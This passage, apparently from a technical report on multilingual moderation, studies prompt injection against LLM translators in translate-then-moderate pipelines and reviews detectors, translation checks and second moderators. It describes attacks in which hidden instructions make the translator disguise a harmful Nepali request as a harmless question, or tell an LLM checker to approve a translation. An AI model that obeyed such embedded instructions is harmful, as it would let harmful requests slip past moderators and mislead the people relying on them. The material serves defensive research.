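The existence probe is probably the better choice for a moderation pipeline. Qin and colleagues added the breach probe to spare honest users whose documents contain someone else's injection. In a chat application, the user normally writes the whole message, and few honest users have a reason to address the translator, so blocking even the attacks that the translator resisted would affect few honest users.

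But the near-perfect figures may not apply to chat. The clean texts in the translation test came from the news, which contains few commands, whereas chat messages consist largely of questions and requests. A detector would have to distinguish instructions meant for the translator from those meant for the chatbot, a finer distinction than the test required. The developer would need to train the probes on real chat messages, though 100 labelled examples were enough for good results in a sentiment test. BASIS also needs access to the model's attention values, so it can't protect a closed translator behind an API.

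Attacks adapted to a defence generally succeed more often than the fixed attacks in these tests. Shilov and colleagues found this for trained separation, and Qin and colleagues found it for BASIS.

A detector in a translate-then-moderate pipeline also has to screen messages in every language except English, but the translation test in *BASIS* used English texts with English injections. The text classifiers' error rates and the probes' results don't show how well either would work on Nepali, for example. A developer who lacks a good moderator for Nepali may well have no good injection detector for the language either.

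Translating the message before screening it doesn't help if the same LLM does the translating, because a successful injection would be missing from the translation that the detector reads. A dedicated translation model could translate the message into English for the detector instead. Its translation might be clumsy, but it would probably keep enough of the injected instruction's meaning for the detector to recognise it.

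## Can a false translation be detected before the moderator relies on it?

A check that compares the translation with the original can usually catch a false translation unrelated to the message, but it is much less likely to catch one that leaves out a single harmful sentence. It also raises many false alarms, because attacks are rare and honest messages are often hard to translate.

The checks in this section come from research on ordinary translation errors. They assess the translator's output, so they don't need to recognise the wording of an attack, unlike the injection detectors in the previous section, which scan only the incoming message. None of the studies below tested these checks against injected instructions, so the results are only a rough guide to how well they would work against an attack.

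### A fault translators already have

Translation models sometimes produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, even without an attacker. Researchers call this a *hallucination*. In an early study, *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) collected examples from a dedicated German-to-English model. One source sentence was about moving into hotel rooms, opening the windows and enjoying the view. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

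Guerreiro and colleagues call this output *fully detached* because it contains none of the source's content. A *strongly detached* output retains a little of it. For example, the model translated a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm as a description of a hotel in central Stockholm.

A false translation that replaces the whole message resembles a fully detached hallucination, since both are good English with the wrong meaning. A check that catches one should often catch the other.

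LLM translators hallucinate too, though rarely. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four commercial LLMs each translated about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages. Three other LLMs picked out suspected hallucinations, and linguists confirmed 5,435 of them. These included untranslated text, text in the wrong language, invented details and endless repetition. The hallucination rate was highest, about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters. It fell for medium-length texts and rose again for long ones. Many chat messages are very short, so the rate in a moderation pipeline may be towards the top of this range.

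### Simple tests of language and length

The hotel example is a convenient test for each check. The German source is "Die Zimmer beziehen, die Fenster mit Aussicht öffnen, tief durchatmen, staunen." The false translation to catch is the sentence about friendly staff.

The simplest test is to check whether the output is in English. The friendly-staff sentence passes, as would any false translation written to get past an English moderator, but the test catches messages that the translator has left untranslated. Wrong-language output made up 69% of GPT-4o mini's hallucinations in Wu and colleagues' collection, although the models there were translating out of English.

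A length test compares the number of characters in the source and the translation. The German sentence has 79 characters and the output has 41, a ratio of 0.52. The reference translation has 86, a ratio of 1.09. A system that accepted only ratios between 0.6 and 1.8, for instance, would flag the output. But normal ratios vary between languages, and an attacker can use the injected instruction to request a sentence of any length.

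Another simple test is to check whether many different messages have the same translation, which could happen if an attacker reuses an injected instruction. Guerreiro and colleagues tried a version of this on low-scoring translations and flagged 47, of which 10 were hallucinations, 19 had lesser errors and 18 were correct. The test would produce more false alarms in chat, where many people send the same greetings.

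### Translating a second time

In the hotel example, round-trip translation would turn the English output back into something like "Das Personal war sehr freundlich und hilfsbereit". This shares no words with the original German, so a program comparing the two German texts would flag it.

An *independent translator* instead translates the original message into English again. It would produce a sentence about rooms, windows and a view, and a program would compare that with the sentence about friendly staff.

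Each method needs one extra translation, but the independent translator is usually the better choice. With it, the program compares two English texts, and the best tools for comparing texts are in English. A round trip for a Nepali message needs a model that writes good Nepali and a program that can compare Nepali sentences. In *HalOmi* (2023), a collection of human-checked translations by Dale, Voita and colleagues, a dedicated translation model hallucinated more when translating from English into low-resource languages than in the opposite direction.

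One security advantage of the round trip is that the model translating back receives only the English output, so it isn't exposed to the injected instruction unless the output repeats it. An independent translator receives the original message, so it should be a dedicated translation model, because two LLMs may both follow the instruction and produce matching false translations.

#### Why word overlap misleads

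Both methods end by comparing two texts in the same language. Counting shared words can rank a false translation above a correct one. In Sun and Miceli-Barone's example about banned films, the reference was "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" An output that answered the question instead of translating it, "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive," scored 39 BLEU. The correct translation, which used "films" and "for offensiveness", scored only 23.

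BLEU gives a translation a higher score when it shares sequences of up to four words with the reference. The answer contains the last six words of the reference in order, while the correct translation matches at most five in a row. BLEU gives no special weight to the word "No" or to the difference between a question and a statement, so a pipeline needs a comparison based on meaning.

### Quality estimation

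COMETKiwi is a widely used quality estimation model trained on past human ratings. It processes the source and the translation with a multilingual language model and predicts the score a human rater would give.

The friendly-staff sentence should get a very low score, but an older model of this type, COMET-QE, often failed on such cases. Guerreiro and colleagues found that it identified fewer than half as many hallucinations as some simple measures of the translator's confidence. This is probably because the human ratings used for training include few very bad translations, so the model learns to rank good translations against mediocre ones.

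Newer models still have this weakness. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that specially designed tests exposed "susceptibility to fluent but semantically irrelevant content". LLM-based evaluators were best at ranking whole translation systems but did worse at scoring individual segments, which is what a moderation pipeline needs. The three best methods for scoring segments all required a human reference translation, which a live pipeline doesn't have.

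For a WMT25 test that used deliberately bad output, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (*MSLC25*, 2025) took translations from six Japanese-to-Chinese models at different stages of training. The worst model's output was almost entirely unreadable, yet the metric UvA-MT rated it about as highly as the competition's good systems. COMETKiwi and MetricX-25, a newer metric built on Google's Gemma 3, also had trouble ranking the worst models. In another test, the researchers paired Chinese text with an empty source, and two of the metrics that use no reference translation gave some of the longer texts middling scores.

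These results cover one language pair and, for the empty sources, 40 short items. None of the 16 language pairs in the main WMT25 evaluation had English as the target. A developer should therefore test a quality estimation model on mismatched sentences in the languages their pipeline handles before relying on it.

### Sentence embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A multilingual embedding model, such as LaBSE, learns to give similar lists to sentences that are translations of each other. If u is the embedding of the source and v that of the translation, their cosine similarity is

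cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u. A result near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the German hotel sentence has the embedding (3, 4, 0), a faithful translation has (4, 3, 0), and the friendly-staff sentence has (0, 1, 5). The faithful translation scores 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and the false one scores 4/(5 × 5.10), or about 0.16.

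*HalOmi* includes LaBSE scores for real translations from English into Spanish:

| English source | Spanish output | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about a television presenter and Wikipedia | Correct translation | 0.95 |
| A name, "Kemet" | Copied unchanged, correctly | 1.00 |
| "Jeez" | "Dios mío", a correct translation | 0.48 |
| A sentence about televisions | Leaves out "in a way" | 0.89 |
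| Two sentences about the discovery of a tomb | Leaves out the second sentence | 0.79 |
| "Oh" | A question meaning "Why don't you do it?" | 0.29 |
| A date and time | A sentence about a social security bill | 0.09 |

An embedding check flags a translation when its similarity score falls below a set threshold. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) used a threshold of 0.80 for 1,485 sentences that eight dedicated translation models translated into English from Sinhala, Sri Lanka's most widely spoken language. The check flagged 1.7% of the best-scoring model's translations and 22% of the worst-scoring model's. Many of the worst model's translations were probably bad, so not all of these flags were false alarms, but the same threshold produces very different workloads with different translators.

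A developer can set the threshold by experiment. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) shuffled reference translations and measured the similarity of the mismatched pairs, which gave the typical score for unrelated sentences. A developer could shuffle known good translations of Nepali messages, then choose a threshold between the scores of the matched and mismatched pairs.

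An embedding check that compares a message with its translation can't detect when the translator has returned the message untranslated, because the similarity between any text and itself is 1. The pipeline therefore also needs to test whether the output is in the target language.

### How well the checks work on unrelated output

The best early comparison is *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022). It tested how well different measures picked out fully detached translations in the German-to-English data from Guerreiro and colleagues, in which professional translators had labelled 3,415 suspicious translations. The last column gives the share of flagged translations that were fully detached when the threshold was set to catch 90% of all fully detached translations.

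| Measure | AUC | Precision at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE similarity | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| Share of the output that depends on the source | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| Whether each text implies the other | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| Translator's own confidence | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Similarity from LASER, an older embedding model | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| COMET-QE | 0.661 | 6.0% |

The data contained 118 fully detached translations. At 70.3% precision, LaBSE therefore flagged about 45 of the other 3,300, a false-alarm rate of roughly 1.4%. COMET-QE had to flag about half of all the translations to catch as many detached ones. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose translations that looked suspicious.

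A newer experiment tests something closer to a false translation. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a detector on Sinhala sentences paired with correct and deliberately damaged English translations. The damage included swapped names, changed numbers and words replaced with their opposites. To check whether the detector was using the Sinhala, they gave it undamaged English translations paired with the wrong source sentences. It flagged all of them, compared with 4.5% when the same translations were paired with their own sources.

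COMET-QE appears to have needed training on bad examples, although this test covered only one language pair and used artificial errors. The detector was also very sensitive, because it flagged any sentence with even one suspect word. It may raise more false alarms in practice, since it learned to treat some harmless synonyms, such as "said" for "stated", as errors.

In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) tested two checks for LLM translators at the translation company Language Weaver. One was a quality estimation model further trained on translations with added text. The other used a word aligner, which links words in the translation to words in the source, and flagged any run of two or more translated words without a link. In the hotel example, hardly any word of the friendly-staff sentence should have a counterpart in the German.

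On a set of LLM translations from a WMT competition, the aligner caught all 54 cases of added text with a precision of 89%, or about seven false alarms. Most of the 54 were refusals or explanations. Catching refusals is useful for moderation because they can otherwise pass as harmless text. However, human raters had given all the good translations in the set perfect scores, so ordinary translations would probably cause more false alarms.

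The same checks did worse on 380 hallucinations from the German data. The quality estimation model caught 25% of them, the aligner 61%, and the two together 68%. Some of the missed outputs were only a word or two long. Vasileva and Sim question the quality of this data, partly because the friendly-staff sentence appears in it 104 times.

### Where an attack differs from a hallucination

Some of the best hallucination detectors use information from inside the translator. If y is the translation, L its length in tokens and x the source, the translator's average confidence is

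(1/L) ∑ₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Guerreiro and colleagues found that the probability a model assigns to its own translation was the best detector that needed no reference translation, because this probability is often low when the model hallucinates. In HalOmi, it was the most consistent method across languages.

A model that obeys an injected instruction to write a harmless sentence may assign that sentence a high probability, so checking the output's probability could fail to detect the false translation. Measuring how much the output depends on the source could also fail. A hallucination largely ignores the source, but an injected false translation depends heavily on one part of it. A pipeline should therefore prefer checks that compare the meaning of the source and the translation and don't rely on the translator's internal signals.

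Comparing meanings is also harder under attack than the hallucination results suggest. In the earlier example of the neighbour's dog, the message mentions dogs and food, so a false translation about dog food shares some of its content. The false translation would probably have a higher similarity score than the friendly-staff sentence, and could exceed the threshold.

### Missing sentences

A translation that omits only the harmful part of a message is harder to catch. In the HalOmi example about the tomb, the translation dropped an entire sentence and still scored 0.79, while the correct translation of "Jeez" scored 0.48. One missing sentence is likely to change the score less in a longer message. Across HalOmi, detectors were generally worse at finding omissions than hallucinations.

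Some checks cannot find omissions. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's detector labels the words of the translation as right or wrong, so it cannot label a missing word. Vasileva and Sim's aligner also looks for translated words with no source, although a developer could run it in the other direction to find source words with no translation. *OTTAWA* (2024) presents an aligner designed to detect both hallucinations and omissions.

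Word-level checks produce many false alarms because good translations don't match word for word. Vasileva and Sim tested their aligner on 197 English-to-Italian translations, 22 of which contained small additions. In one, the translator had inserted "North Korea" into a sentence that did not name a country. The aligner caught 17 of the 22, but it also flagged 59 of the other 175 translations. It flagged some of these because it failed to match a single English verb to its longer Italian equivalent, and a few because the translator had helpfully spelled something out. The quality estimation model raised no false alarms on this set but caught only 4 of the 22 additions.

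Comparing sentences is a possible compromise. The system splits the message into sentences s₁ … sₙ and the translation into t₁ … tₘ, finds the best match for each source sentence, and takes the worst of these scores:

coverage = minᵢ maxⱼ cos(sᵢ, tⱼ)

If the translation omits the question about poison, that question's best match is a sentence with a different meaning, and the low score is no longer hidden by averaging. Translating each sentence separately makes the matching easier, since the system already knows which translation belongs to which source sentence. However, scores are less reliable for short sentences, and translators sometimes have good reasons to merge or split sentences.

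### Rare languages and informal writing

The checks tend to be weakest in the languages where developers are most likely to need a translate-then-moderate pipeline. HalOmi covers 18 translation directions and scores each detector by how often it ranks a worse translation below a better one. The best score for detecting hallucinations was 0.89 in high-resource languages such as German and Arabic, but 0.79 in the low-resource languages Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The method that tests whether the source and translation imply each other did very well in German, but was close to chance in the low-resource languages.

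The main exception among the external checks was BLASER-QE, which uses a multilingual embedding model and was trained to predict similarity of meaning. It matched the best methods in high-resource languages and beat them in low-resource ones. It also takes no instructions, so it is a reasonable first choice for a moderation pipeline.

Informal writing causes false alarms because its meaning often depends on context. Dale and colleagues suggest that the correct translation of "Jeez" scored poorly because the word has many possible meanings. Spoken-style Sinhala often leaves out the subject, so the English translation has to add one, and Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's detector can wrongly flag the added word as invented.

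Messages that mix languages create another difficulty. A Nepali message may contain English words that the translator should copy, so a test for untranslated text can't flag every word the two texts share. Embedding models may also give high scores to a translation that is partly in the wrong language, because they are designed to ignore which language a sentence is in.

### Checkers that read the injected instruction

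A developer could also ask a general-purpose LLM whether the translation is faithful, since an LLM can recognise synonyms, slang and missing sentences. Wu and colleagues' panel of three LLMs agreed with human labels on 93.68% of invented details and on nearly 100% of the other types of hallucination.

But that result is weak evidence of how the panel would perform in a moderation pipeline. The same three LLMs had selected the cases for the linguists to confirm, so any hallucinations the LLMs missed never entered the test. The test also contained no correct translations, so it did not measure false alarms.

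The larger problem is that an LLM checker has to read the original message, so an attacker can add a second instruction telling the checker to approve the translation. Hidden text in a CV that tells an LLM recruiter to approve the candidate works the same way. Translating the message before the checker reads it doesn't remove the risk, because a faithful translation includes the instruction.

A checker may be easier to protect than a translator, since it only has to return a verdict. In Qin and colleagues' tests, hardening the prompt protected Qwen3 32B far better when it classified sentiment than when it translated. However, an attacker targeting a checker would try to make it return a normal-looking verdict, such as "faithful", rather than the fixed string used in those tests, and could also adapt the wording to the defence.

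COMETKiwi, LaBSE and word aligners don't follow written instructions, so this attack doesn't work on them, though they can still make mistakes. Some newer quality estimation systems, including several entries in the WMT25 evaluation, prompt a general-purpose LLM and are potentially vulnerable. A developer should find out which type a system is before using it as a security check. If an LLM checker is accurate enough to be worth including, it is safer to let it raise alarms but not cancel those from other checks.

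### Most alarms are false

Suppose a pipeline receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks that produce a false translation. A check detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It raises

0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094 alarms

Only 95 of the alarms are real, or about 0.9%. More generally, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of messages that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

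dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. The table shows the effect of changing the check, again with invented rates.

| Check | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check: 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Stricter threshold: 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Two independent checks, alarm if both flag the message | 90 | 100 | 47% |
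| Two independent checks, alarm if either flags it | 99.8 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring two checks to agree is less effective than it looks, because real checks are not independent. A short slang message can confuse both an embedding model and a quality estimation model, so the true number of false alarms would be higher than 100. Checks of different kinds, such as sentence similarity and agreement with an independent translator, are more likely to make different mistakes.

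The false alarm rate may also be higher than 1%. At the 4.5% rate that Obeysekara and Jayatilleke measured on correct translations, the pipeline would produce about 45,000 false alarms. They warn that their thresholds flag too many real translations because half of the sentences in their tuning data were wrong. A developer should set thresholds on ordinary traffic, where nearly all translations are acceptable.

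Some of the "false" alarms will be ordinary hallucinations. At a rate of 0.24%, a million messages would contain 2,400 of them, far more than the 100 attacks. An alarm on one of these still correctly flags a bad translation, which makes the moderator's verdict unreliable whether or not there was an attack.

### What to do with an alarm

An alarm means that the moderator may have judged the wrong text. The system should therefore set aside the translation and any verdict based on it, and get a better translation:

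1. Translate the message again with a different model, preferably a dedicated translation model.
2. Run the checks on the new translation.
3. If it passes, send it to the moderator for a new verdict.
4. If it fails, hold the message and use a method that doesn't depend on the translation, such as a moderator that reads the original language or a human reviewer.

Guerreiro and colleagues showed that retranslating works well for ordinary hallucinations. When their detector flagged a translation, they generated several alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the same model, then kept the one with the best score. This raised the share of correct translations among the flagged cases from 33% to 85%. Retranslating with the same model is much less promising against an injected instruction, because the instruction is still in the input on every attempt.

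In the example above, translating every flagged message a second time would add only about 1% to the number of translations. Sending all 10,094 alarms to human reviewers would take 84 hours at 30 seconds each, so the automatic steps should come first. Blocking every flagged message would take even less work, but it would reject about 10,000 messages that contain no attack in order to stop 95 that do, and it would mostly affect speakers of poorly supported languages.

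An alarm is poor grounds for punishing a user. Repeated alarms from one account are stronger evidence of an attack, but someone who often writes slang in Nepali could trigger them too. A reviewer should read the original messages before taking action against the account.

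## How can the pipeline be arranged so that a false translation does less harm?

The safest arrangement for a chatbot is to send the target model only the translation that the moderator approved. An attacker who tricks the translator into producing a harmless false translation then gets only an answer to a harmless question. If an application needs the original text, its developer can add a moderator that reads the original language, moderate the target model's answer, or hold messages whose translation looks wrong. These options depend on how well the moderators handle the user's language, and moderators often perform poorly in less common languages.

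The table shows what happens to the attack about poisoning a neighbour's dog under each arrangement. In every row, the translator has followed the injected instruction and written a question about dog food.

| Arrangement | What happens to the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pipeline | The moderator passes the dog food question, and the chatbot receives the Nepali request for poison | The moderator never reads the request |
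| Forward the translation | The chatbot receives the dog food question and answers that | Translation can make honest users' answers worse |
| Add a moderator for the original | It reads the Nepali request and should block it | It may be unreliable in Nepali |
| Moderate the answer | The chatbot may explain how to poison a dog, and a moderator should block the explanation | Moderators recognise harmful answers less well than harmful requests |
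| Hold suspicious translations | The dog food question is fluent English, so it passes unless another check objects | It needs a good check and people who read Nepali |

### Forwarding the translation

If the system forwards the translation T(x) instead of the original x, the user receives

B(A(T(x)))

where B translates the answer back into the user's language. The moderator and the target model now read the same text. If that text is harmless, it makes no difference to safety whether an injected instruction, a refusal or an ordinary mistranslation produced it. The moderator can still misjudge a harmful translation, so this arrangement removes only the mistakes that come from a difference between T(x) and x.

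The developer has to keep the original message out of everything the target model reads. In a longer conversation, for example, the stored history should contain only the translations, because an original message there would expose the model to the harmful request.

#### The effect on answers

Developers usually forward the original because they expect better answers from it, but the measurements are mixed. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2,610 questions in 14 languages about everyday situations that require local knowledge. The model answered 44.48% correctly in the original language and 36.40% after GPT-4o translated the questions into English. The questions required the model to infer the country from clues such as vocabulary and institutions, which translation can remove, so accuracy probably falls less on ordinary questions.

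Even a small mistranslation can lead a model to the wrong answer. In an example from *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), a question says that someone sent two letters to each of several people. A model that reasoned in English took this to mean two letters in total and answered incorrectly, but it answered correctly when it reasoned in the question's own language.

Translation can also improve answers if the target model is weak in the user's language. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) measured how accurately two models checked claims when they had the correct evidence:

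| Model and language | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama, Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen, Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, Greek | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Llama still scored far lower on translated Romanian than on claims in English, where it reached 80%, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to lost context.

In *No One Fits All* (2026), translating questions into English first raised average accuracy across ten languages from 72.3% to 81.7%. Most of the gain came from the two languages where the model had been weakest, and the average for the other eight rose by only 3 points. The same model translated and answered the questions, so it still had access to the original text, unlike a model that receives only the translation.

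*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) also found that English translations usually helped, but they reduced the performance of Command R+, which was trained on more languages than the other models. Forwarding the translation is therefore likely to reduce performance most when the target model is already good at the user's language.

*Beyond English* (2025) found that translating only selected parts of a prompt, such as the context but not the question, gave better answers than translating all or none of it. This could work safely in a moderation pipeline only if the moderator received exactly the same mixed-language text as the target model. The moderator would then need to be able to read any part left in Nepali.

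#### Translating the answer back

These studies mostly scored short or multiple-choice answers, so they provide little evidence about the second translation, from English into the user's language. The main loss there is probably tone. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that LLMs tend to translate everything into clean, formal prose, so a terse message full of slang comes back as a polished sentence. It counters this by making the translator state the tone of the source before translating it.

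The loss may be smaller than it appears, because chatbots don't write like native speakers anyway. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found features typical of translated text in what LLMs write directly, especially in languages other than English.

The extra translation also adds cost and delay, and it rules out some tasks. A chatbot that receives only English can't correct the grammar of a Nepali letter or explain a Nepali pun.

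#### Why it fails for published posts

Forwarding the translation can't protect a social network or a comment section, because other users read the original post. If a false translation turns a threat in Nepali into a remark about dog food, the moderator approves the remark and Nepali readers see the threat. Publishing the English version instead would defeat the purpose of posting in Nepali. These platforms also have no chatbot answer to moderate, so they have to judge the original or hold posts for review.

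### Adding a moderator that reads the original

A moderator that reads the original text doesn't depend on the translator, and several such moderators now cover many languages. PolyGuard (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 17, though not Nepali. HaloGuard covers 46, including Nepali. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier for 100 languages that was trained on only 13, chosen to represent groups of similar languages.

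Covering a language doesn't guarantee good results in it. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful messages that the moderator flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares moderators on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic text. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

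| Moderator | English | Arabic | Korean | Indonesian | Languages not listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 52.9 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict setting | 92.1 | 88.4 | 86.3 | 75.3 | 83.9 |

WildGuard, which was trained on English data, nearly stops working in Arabic, while the two moderators built for many languages lose much less performance. *SEALGuard* (2025) shows the same problem in a moderator that blocks a harmful request in English but passes it in Lao.

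A moderator can fail by missing harmful text or by flagging harmless text. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed most of the harmful text in RTP-LX but rarely flagged harmless text, with a recall of 29% and a precision of 95%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* groups its results by region, but the averages appear to cover only the 17 languages in Kumar and colleagues' test set, which has just one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai.

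| Language | False alarms, 0.8B model | Harm missed, 0.8B model | False alarms, 4B model | Harm missed, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

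HaloGuard would probably catch the request about poison in Hindi, but it would also block most harmless Hindi messages. Its developers blame a shortage of training data, which they say arose partly because translators more often refused to translate harmful examples for low-resource languages.

Sabadin and colleagues found large gaps between languages in a harder test. Its harmful examples expressed hatred without slurs or swearing, and its harmless examples resembled hate speech, for instance because they quoted it to object to it. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of the harmful examples in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed 0.7%, 15.9% and 40.0% respectively, but it flagged more than half of the harmless examples in every language. These models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so the test was outside their intended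 task.

#### Comparing embeddings without translating

A simpler moderator compares the message with a list of known harmful requests. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a list of 13,811 English prompts. Their filter computes a multilingual embedding f(x) of the incoming message and finds its highest similarity to any embedding c in the list C:

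s(x) = max cos(f(x), c), over all c in C

It blocks the message if s(x) reaches a threshold. Like other embedding checks, the filter doesn't follow instructions in the text.

The filter works well only on familiar attacks. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 78.5% to 91.9% of harmful prompts across English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic in a test dominated by standard attack templates. In a test with more varied harmful prompts, it caught 3.3% to 6.4%. English had the lowest score in that test, so the main problem was the variety of the prompts, not their language.

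Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter cut successful attacks by an average of 96.2% on another set of prompts. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 20% to 26% of that set's harmful prompts. The 96.2% figure probably reflects a looser threshold that would block many honest users.

#### Evidence from guards for AI agents

The October 2026 study *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* tested 19 models that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. The researchers translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left everything else unchanged, including the agent's actions, so any change in a model's verdict beyond its normal variation was an effect of language.

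All of the significant losses of recall were in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. No guard with 12 billion or more had one in any language it was tested in. The largest loss was 7.4 percentage points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. That guard caught only 54% of unsafe actions even when the request was in English.

Mid-sized guards (12 to 30 billion parameters) tended instead to block more safe actions, by up to 5 points. The errors were concentrated in a few requests. A smaller guard, TS-Guard, blocked 12% of the steps in one hotel search when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish.

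These results are encouraging for large moderators, but they don't transfer directly to moderating messages. The guards judged actions that were still described in English, and could often do so without the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so its perfect stability isn't evidence that it can moderate Amharic. The researchers didn't run several of the large guards on Swahili or Amharic, and they didn't test whether translating requests before the guard reads them would help.

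#### Instructions aimed at the second moderator

If the second moderator is an LLM, an attacker can direct instructions at both it and the translator. *AprielGuard* shows that a model that is good at detecting harmful content isn't necessarily good at detecting manipulation. On English tests, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 87% to 94% of harmful content, depending on its setting, but only 33% to 41% of adversarial messages. The AprielGuard model caught 92% of the adversarial messages but wrongly flagged 11% of the ordinary ones.

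The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3Guard, because AprielGuard's developers count a harmless trick, such as telling a chatbot to ignore its task and say hello, as adversarial. A moderator can stop the attack on the pipeline without flagging such tricks, but it must recognise the request for poison and keep judging the message when part of the text tells it not to.

### What two moderators can and cannot add

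Suppose the moderator of the translation misses 30% of harmful messages, the moderator of the original misses 20%, and the system blocks a message if either objects. A harmful message then gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance is

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

If the moderators' failures overlap as much as possible, the first misses every message that the second misses, so the chance that both miss a message is 0.20. The first moderator then adds no protection beyond what the second provides.

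Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If p and q are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes, the chance that both miss is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With a correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.183, or about 0.115, nearly twice the figure for independent mistakes.

Blocking a message when either moderator flags it increases false alarms. If one moderator wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and the other wrongly flags 10%, the system blocks 14.5% of them (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) when the mistakes are independent, and 15% when they never overlap.

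The figure of 0.06 also doesn't apply once a translator has followed an injected instruction. The moderator that checks the translation then sees a harmless sentence, so its miss rate is close to 100%. The chance that both moderators miss is about 1 × 0.20 = 0.20, the same as if the system had only the second moderator. A developer should therefore choose a second moderator that is good enough to work alone.

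#### Why related models fail together

Models from the same family often share training data, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) and sometimes the same starting weights. If the original model learned little Nepali, two moderators built from it will probably struggle with the same Nepali messages. X-Guard's moderator and the strongest version of PolyGuard are both built from Qwen 2.5, so combining them would provide less variety than combining moderators from different families.

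Training data can also lead models from different families to share errors. Kumar and colleagues translated much of PolyGuard's training data with NLLB and an LLM from the Tower family. If a pipeline uses one of these translators, a phrase that the translator often mistranslates could mislead both moderators.

Sabadin and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't prove it. In Hindi written in Latin letters, all three Qwen-based moderators separated hateful from harmless examples barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. A classifier from a different family reached 0.64, although it was worse than the larger Qwen-based moderators in most other languages. In Arabic, the different family made little difference. A developer can measure the overlap by running both moderators on the same labelled messages and counting how many harmful ones they both miss.

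### Moderating the answer

A second moderator can also check the target model's answer before the user sees it. In the attack on the pipeline, this moderator would see the instructions for poisoning a dog, regardless of the translation the first moderator received. If the target model refuses the request or the injected instruction diverts it, the answer contains nothing harmful to block. The attacker also has less control over the answer than over the message, because the target model writes the answer.

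Harmful answers seem to be harder to recognise than harmful requests. On Kumar and colleagues' multilingual test, the best version of PolyGuard had an F1 score of 87.1 for requests and 74.1 for answers. Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0 and 65.7. The request and answer scores aren't strictly comparable, since F1 also depends on how common harmful examples are. But a plausible reason for the difference, suggested by *SingGuard*, is that the moderator has to recognise harmful help even when it appears as a brief agreement or in technical jargon.

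A moderator often needs the question to understand the answer. "Mix it into the food" is harmless advice if "it" is a vitamin but not if it is a poison. If the system supplies the false translation as the question, the moderator reads a question about dog food followed by that advice, and may pass it. The system should instead supply the original question, or have the moderator judge the answer alone, although some harmful answers will then look innocent.

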